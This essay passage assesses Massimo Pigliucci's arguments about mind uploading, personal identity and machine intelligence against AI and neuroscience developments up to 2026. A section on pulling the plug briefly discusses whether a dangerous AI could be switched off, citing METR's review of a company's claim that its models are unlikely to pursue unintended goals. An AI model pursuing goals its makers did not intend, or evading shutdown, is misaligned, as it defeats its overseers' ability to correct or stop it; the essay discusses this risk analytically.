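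When a reader asked him in 2011 about replacing a brain's neurons one by one with silicon parts, Pigliucci guessed that something would go badly wrong early on and the patient would die. He thought Chalmers's thought experiment proved nothing, because only a real experiment could rule this out. He agreed that the replacement would work if the new neurons were made of proteins and released the same chemicals as the old ones, but said that this happens in our bodies anyway and has nothing to do with uploading. His guess about silicon may well be right, but Chalmers was asking what would happen if the silicon parts did what neurons do, and if the patient died, they wouldn't have been doing that.

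Danaher reconstructs this part of the chapter as an argument that a conscious upload is possible only if we know how to build a functional isomorph, and that because we don't know how, it is impossible. In that form the argument fails, because aeroplanes were possible in 1800 even though nobody knew how to build one. Our ignorance is a reason to suspend judgement, and perhaps to refuse to be uploaded.

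Pigliucci's main complaint was that supporters of uploading hadn't done the work needed to show that it was possible. "I never said something like that cannot be done in principle," he told a reader in 2011, though he called uploading incoherent "at least as presented" and said later in the same discussion that he didn't think it was possible. In his introduction to *Intelligence Unbound*, Blackford reports a similar concession in Pigliucci's 2014 chapter. Pigliucci denied that a machine could be conscious merely by processing information as a digital computer does, but he allowed that some unknown physical system might have the same powers as a brain.

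He was much less cautious in accusing his opponents of dualism, the view that the mind is something over and above the physical body. He argued that if they thought a mind could leave its brain behind, they must be treating it as a separate thing. This doesn't follow, because an upload would always be running on some physical machine. You can copy a song from a record to a phone without believing that the song could exist without any physical medium. SelfAwarePatterns called the charge "silly" and said that the only dualism involved was the ordinary kind between software and hardware.

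### Newer arguments about living matter

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2026 that consciousness probably belongs to living things and that computation alone is unlikely to produce it. We can separate a computer's program from the machine that runs it, but Seth doubts that we can do the same with a brain, because what its cells do is bound up with keeping themselves alive. Some neurons, for instance, seem to fire partly to deal with the waste products of their own metabolism. A silicon part that did everything such a neuron does would need a metabolism too. This example makes Pigliucci's point about chemistry more precise by identifying something neurons do that chips don't.

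A functionalist can reply that an upload doesn't need to produce any waste. If waste affects when a neuron fires, the model has to include that effect, just as a flight simulator has to include the weight of the fuel without carrying any. Chalmers had already allowed for copying parts smaller than a neuron where they are relevant. I think this reply succeeds if consciousness depends on the pattern of activity in the brain, but not if it depends on the processes that keep an organism alive. Nobody has found a way to test which is true.

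Another problem is that calling two systems "functionally equivalent" requires choosing a level of detail. A chip, for example, counts any voltage within a certain range as a 1, and physics doesn't dictate exactly where that range should end. But whether I am in pain right now seems to be a definite fact that doesn't depend on where anyone draws a line. If all experiences are definite in this way, it is hard to see how they could depend on categories with blurry edges. Functionalists might answer that experience has blurry edges too, as when someone is falling asleep, or that a copy could be made detailed enough that the choice of level no longer mattered.

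In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, the philosopher Wang argues that consciousness depends on processes in a specific physical system that continually use up energy, so copying a structure can't transfer consciousness elsewhere. "Mortal computation" is computation that can't be separated from the particular hardware it runs on and that ends when the hardware does. On this view, anyone hoping to survive by uploading faces a dilemma. If the upload isn't conscious, its survival is worthless, and if it is, the consciousness is "its" and not "mine".

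### Would the upload be you?

Pigliucci also used a shorter argument to reach a similar conclusion about survival. Suppose a machine scans your brain, builds a working copy, and leaves you unharmed. Most people would say that you are still you and the thing in the computer is a copy. Now suppose the machine destroys your brain after making the copy. The copy is the same as in the first case, so destroying your brain can't turn it into you. Pigliucci concluded that anyone who chose destructive uploading would be committing suicide. For the same reason, he thought it obvious that Captain Kirk dies every time he steps into the *Star Trek* transporter.

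Danaher agreed with the reasoning but pointed out that Chalmers had already used it. In Chalmers's version, a man named Dave has a nondestructive upload, which leaves "BioDave" with the old brain and "DigiDave" in the computer. It seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's house and friends, because BioDave is Dave. If DigiDave isn't Dave in this case, it is unclear why he would be Dave when the original brain is gone.

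Chalmers discussed two ways out:

- On a "closest continuer" theory, Dave survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him. That is BioDave if he exists and DigiDave if he doesn't. The drawback is that whether DigiDave is Dave then depends on what happens to somebody else.
- Dave might split in two, like a person whose brain halves go into separate bodies. He wouldn't be identical to either of the two resulting people, but he might survive as both, in the sense of survival that matters. Chalmers thought this was the optimist's best reply.

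Danaher found the closest continuer theory odd and thought splitting was a stretch, because BioDave is just the original Dave with a new name. A commenter on the SelfAwarePatterns post defended splitting by comparing it to a fork in a river. Neither branch is the "real" river, and if one dries up at the fork, the river continues along the other.

In 2011 Pigliucci asked his readers whether they would agree to be uploaded on the condition that someone shot the original. One said he would if the upload were healthier or cleverer, and compared shooting the original to burning one copy of a book when another exists. Pigliucci found the comparison disturbing. A reader who believed in uploading agreed, on the grounds that each copy of a person would be as conscious as the first.

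In *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (2021), Goldwater argues that someone can be uploaded only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, rather than a particular thing, like the paperback on your shelf. There could then be many instances of you, just as there can be many copies of a novel. The leading theories of personal identity assume that a mind is a particular thing, so Goldwater thinks uploading is incompatible with all of them, including the psychological theories that supporters of uploading usually rely on.

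Philosophers were divided on the closely related case of teletransportation. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, cited by Chalmers, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 percent towards the view that the traveller dies. Those who held a psychological view of identity favoured survival over death by 67 percent to 22, while those who held a biological view favoured death over survival by 70 percent to 12. Pigliucci's common-sense answer is respectable, but far from obvious to the people who study the question.

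Danaher's more serious complaint was that the chapter left out gradual uploading, the method Chalmers thought safest. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with an equivalent silicon circuit every month for 100 months. Dave₁ is the result after one month, Dave₂ after two, and so on. Replacing 1 percent of a brain doesn't seem enough to turn someone into a different person, so Dave₁ is Dave, Dave₂ is Dave₁, and every later Dave is the same person as the one before. If a = b and b = c, then a = c, so it follows that Dave₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left, is Dave.

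We should be suspicious of arguments with this form. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but if you keep going you end up with no heap. Perhaps Dave survives to a slightly smaller degree each month, and the process kills him slowly. Chalmers replied that the matter in our brains is also replaced over the years, and we don't usually think this is killing us. If someone insists that there is one fatal month, the surgeons can take smaller steps, until replacing a single neuron would have to kill him.

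Chalmers then imagined the gradual replacement taking hours, then minutes, then seconds. If Dave survives all of these, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive having his entire brain replaced at once, which is destructive uploading. So Chalmers had one argument that destructive uploading is death and another that it is survival, and they can't both be sound. He thought the best reply for a pessimist was that the intermediate stages matter because they carry the person from the old brain to the new one. He leaned towards thinking that a person would survive destructive uploading, but was reasonably confident only about gradual uploading.

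Pigliucci's guess that the patient would die on the operating table applies here too, but it doesn't settle whether Dave would survive if the operation worked. Pigliucci's own account of identity suggests that Dave might. In 2011 he wrote that being the same person requires at least psychological continuity and an unbroken path through space and time. A copy made by scanning has the first but not the second, which is why he thought it was only a copy. But if surgeons put silicon circuits into Dave's head one at a time while he is awake, Dave has both. Pigliucci did say that identity "may also require" biological continuity, which would rule out silicon. He needs this third condition to count gradual uploading as death, but his only argument for it in that discussion was a prediction that the silicon wouldn't work.

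## How have his arguments fared as AI and brain science advanced?

Nobody has run an experiment to test Pigliucci's guess that a patient with silicon neurons would die, though one could. Some of his other claims couldn't be settled that way. If technicians scanned your brain and started up a copy, everyone could agree about what the machines had done and still disagree about whether the copy was you. The arrival of superintelligence wouldn't settle his complaint that Chalmers shifted the burden of proof either, because the complaint is about Chalmers's reasoning rather than his conclusion.

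The table lists the claims that events can at least partly test.

| Year | What Pigliucci claimed | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | AI had "little progress to show" after decades of attempts | AI systems did paid freelance work and proved new theorems | Harsh then, badly out of date now |
| 2009 | Human intelligence may not be algorithmic, which probably explains the lack of progress | Programs on ordinary computers did research mathematics | The explanation failed; how brains work is still open |
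| 2009 | Computing power is not what stands between machines and intelligence | Better methods brought most of the recent gains, but they needed enormous amounts of computing | Half right |
| 2009 | The easiest way to stop a dangerous AI is to unplug it | Leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown and wanted laws to help bring it about | Untested, but harder than he supposed |
| 2011 | Kurzweil's forecast for 2010 had failed | Parts of it came true later | Right |
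| 2011 | Replacing neurons with silicon would kill the patient | Nobody had tried it | Untested |
| 2011 | Supporters of uploading had not shown that it was possible | Researchers had mapped a fly's brain, but not a human one | Still right |

### What AI can do now

One reader of the 2009 post agreed that AI had achieved little, and wrote that molecular biology had achieved far more after starting at about the same time. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

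Pigliucci's example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He told a reader that if computing power were the same as intelligence, Deep Blue would be vastly more intelligent than Kasparov, when in fact it was just better at chess. This was a fair point about Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second but could only play chess. It doesn't apply to the leading models of 2026, because a single model can write software, discuss a contract and prove a theorem.

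One measure of AI progress is how much paid work AI agents can do. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, which still fell short on more than half of the projects.

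ARC-AGI-3 tests another ability Deep Blue lacked, coping with an unfamiliar situation. It puts the player into a series of small game-like worlds without explaining the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every world, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 percent. With a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent.

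Some of the new mathematics is also hard to describe as mere calculation. In the 3SUM problem, the task is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. (In the list 3, 8, −11, 20, the first three do.) The method that students learn takes about n² steps for n numbers, so a list ten times as long takes a hundred times as many steps. Researchers tried for decades to lower that exponent of 2, and made so little progress that theorists adopted the working assumption that nobody could. They made the same assumption about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the exponent is 3.

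*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

The practical speedup is tiny, since n^1.9992 is only about 1 percent smaller than n² for a list of a million numbers, but the method is more interesting. It computes selected entries in the product of two long, thin grids of numbers by taking a matrix multiplication method from 1982 and leaving out the steps that matter only for unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other methods and failed, but the 1982 method rests on an identity with the right kind of pattern. Earlier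 researchers had shown how to convert 3SUM and the shortest-paths problem into a problem about triangles in networks, which they took as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. The new algorithm solves the relevant version of the triangle problem faster, so the same conversions give faster solutions to the original problems.

Nobody could have programmed this algorithm into Claude, because nobody knew it. That bears on a claim by another of Pigliucci's readers, who thought it "highly improbable" that a computer would ever be greater than the sum of the people who program it.

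Models still make mistakes that few people would make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people, chosen because a model's failure on them would be surprising. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Some drop is expected, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with errors falling at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The drop still matters for any long job in which one mistake can spoil the result.

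The main weakness was visual perception, which accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did with text. Kelly and colleagues contrast these failures with the models' successes in advanced mathematics, such as helping to make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. We would assume that a person with a talent for research mathematics could count mugs. The models' uneven abilities fit Pigliucci's suspicion that intelligence is not a single quantity on a simple scale.

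### Algorithms and computing power

Pigliucci suggested that AI had made so little progress because human intelligence may not run on algorithms, or at least not the kind computer programs use. Some readers accused him of believing in a mystical life force. He replied that he meant only that brains are not directly analogous to computers.

Language models run on algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures, so they show that algorithms can do a good deal of what we call intellectual work when people do it. They don't show that human brains do it the same way, so the modest claim in Pigliucci's answer survives. But his use of that claim to explain why AI was stuck fails, because machines did not have to work the way brains do to make progress.

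In 2009 it was still natural to picture an intelligent program as a long list of rules written by programmers. Nobody writes the rules a language model follows. Engineers write a training program, which adjusts billions of numbers to make the model better at predicting text or solving problems, and even they only partly understand the result. If a "computer program" has to be a set of rules that someone thought of, Pigliucci was right that intelligence needed something different, although it still ran on a computer.

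He was also partly right that computing power was not the obstacle. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had been the main cause of recent gains in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

But that limit is still enormous. The fastest supercomputer when Pigliucci heard Chalmers speak could do about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations would have taken it roughly 1,800 years. A training run a tenth of the size would have taken 180 years. AI researchers in 2009 could not have trained a modern model even with complete instructions. Kaplan, too, called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers also need computers to find better algorithms, because they do so largely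 by trying things out.

### Extrapolation and Kurzweil's dates

Pigliucci's objection to extrapolation still has defenders. The computational neuroscientist Romain Brette takes it up in *Will AI solve biology?*, a reply to Anthropic head Dario Amodei, who expects AI to solve most problems in biology within five years. Brette finds two fallacies in Amodei's reasoning. One is to conclude that AI will soon exceed human intelligence in every area because it has been getting smarter. The other is to argue from AI's success on problems that everyone thought it couldn't solve.

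The Remote Labor Index illustrates the first well. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Another such rise would take it past 600 percent, but an agent can't complete more than 100 percent of the projects. Growth has to slow at some point, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether that will happen at 50 percent or at 99.

Pigliucci's objection to the futurists' extrapolations also applies to his own argument. He looked at decades of slow progress and inferred that something about intelligence was probably keeping it out of reach of computer programs. He too was extrapolating from a trend, and he understood its causes no better than the futurists understood the causes of theirs. Theorists made the same kind of bet when they assumed that nobody would beat the standard method for 3SUM, but they called their assumption a hypothesis.

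Grba (2025), an artist and scholar in Belgrade, objects instead that speculation about superintelligence and the Singularity drives the AI industry's practices and fuels the rhetoric of companies and pundits. This is probably true, but like Pigliucci's jokes about Kurzweil's religious tone, it is more about why people make these forecasts than about whether the forecasts are right.

Kurzweil's forecasts can be checked because they come with dates. In 2011 Pigliucci mocked one from 2005, which he had found in a critical article by the science journalist John Rennie. Kurzweil had said that "by 2010 computers will disappear" and described what would replace them. The prediction had five parts, and some fared better than others.

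| Kurzweil's prediction for 2010 | In 2010 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers vanish into clothing and the surroundings | No; people used laptops and phones | Partly; watches, earphones and speakers contain computers, but people still carry phones |
| Devices write images directly onto the retina | Only in laboratories and a few specialist devices | Still rare; most headsets use small screens |
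| Full-immersion virtual reality | No | Partly; headsets surround the eyes and ears but leave out most of the other senses |
| Augmented reality, which adds images to the real scene | Barely; a few phone apps put labels on the camera view | Yes, on phones, headsets and some glasses |
| People interact with virtual personalities | Only crude ones | Yes |

Pigliucci was right to say "Oops" in 2011. By 2026, Kurzweil could be credited with foreseeing much of what was coming, though a strict judge could say he had missed the date on nearly everything. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which appears on a University of Southern California website, Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 percent in 2010, and some independent estimates have been much lower. It seems fair to judge him strictly on dates, because his law of accelerating returns is a claim about the pace of technology, and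 predictions based on a correct law of that kind shouldn't be a decade late.

Ray Kurzweil's two best-known forecasts are not yet due. He has repeatedly predicted that an AI will match every human ability by 2029, and he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with machines. In October 2025, the best AI agent could complete one-fortieth of a collection of freelance projects that need only a computer. That share has since risen to two-fifths. This is still far short of everything a human can do, but the increase is large enough that it would be rash to call the 2029 forecast wrong already.

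### Pulling the plug

In 2009 Pigliucci thought the easiest way to stop a dangerous AI would be to unplug it. That requires knowing that the AI is dangerous. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their makers had not intended. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

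This is some support for Pigliucci's view. If the models of 2026 are too limited to cause a catastrophe, people can probably still switch them off. But this safety shrinks as the models improve, and METR's criticism suggests that people might not notice when it is gone.

People also have to be willing to pull the plug. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed laws that would let the government block risky training and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory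 capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

Even if Sacks is right about the motives, on Pigliucci's view it is odd that anyone should need a law, since these companies own the machines and could turn them off today. The likeliest explanation, which Chalmers heard at West Point, is that nobody wants to stop while a rival carries on. Unplugging one computer is easy, but a slowdown requires many competitors to act together.

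### How close is a copy of a human brain?

Uploading has advanced much less than AI. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Six months later the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and fills more than a million cubic millimetres.

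Emulating a brain requires a working model as well as a map. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly map to build a simple computer model of the fly's brain. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube became active, as they do in a living fly. The model also predicted which other neurons take part, and experiments on real flies mostly confirmed these predictions.

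The model treats neurons as nearly interchangeable, leaves out hormones and many of the brain's slower chemical signals, and does not learn. Its success counts slightly against Pigliucci's emphasis on chemistry, since it reproduced a piece of behaviour without most of the chemistry. But that behaviour was a feeding reflex, and nobody claims that the model experiences the taste of sugar. The worm is also a reason for caution, because as of 2025, nearly 40 years after its wiring diagram was published, no simulation did everything the worm does. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not exactly how strongly they affect one another or how that changes with experience.

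Faster computers won't supply this information. By November 2025 the fastest supercomputer was around 170 times faster than the Japanese machine that Blackford and Broderick described. If this rate continues, one that can keep pace with a human brain should arrive in the 2040s, about the time projected in their book's introduction. But the Japanese team had connected its simulated neurons at random because nobody knew the real wiring, so running the same simulation at full speed would not reproduce any actual person's brain. Pigliucci's point that computing power is not the main obstacle is therefore stronger for uploading than it was for AI.

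*The Simulation That Failed*, a Substack essay, reports that the neuroscientist Dobromir Rahnev thinks uploading is very likely possible but might not happen for 200 years or so. Nobody can put a reliable date on something that far away. Someone can share Rahnev's optimism about what is possible and still agree with Pigliucci that supporters of uploading haven't yet shown how to do it.

### What has Pigliucci said since?

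Pigliucci has returned to these subjects in at least two interviews since the start of 2020, both with the podcaster Nikola Danaylov, who uses the pen name Socrates. One theme of the May 2020 interview was that technology is not enough, because it is "the how not the why or what". *Massimo Pigliucci on Story, Virtue, Character and AI* (Danaylov, 2022) covered transhumanism and AI as "technocrat solutions" to human flaws. Danaylov posted it on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was too early for a considered response to the chatbots that followed.

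These phrases come from Danaylov's descriptions of the interviews, which list topics but not Pigliucci's conclusions. "Technocrat solutions" sounds sceptical, but someone could expect AI to become extremely intelligent and still doubt that it can make anyone wiser or kinder. The descriptions are too brief to show whether his view of machine intelligence has changed.
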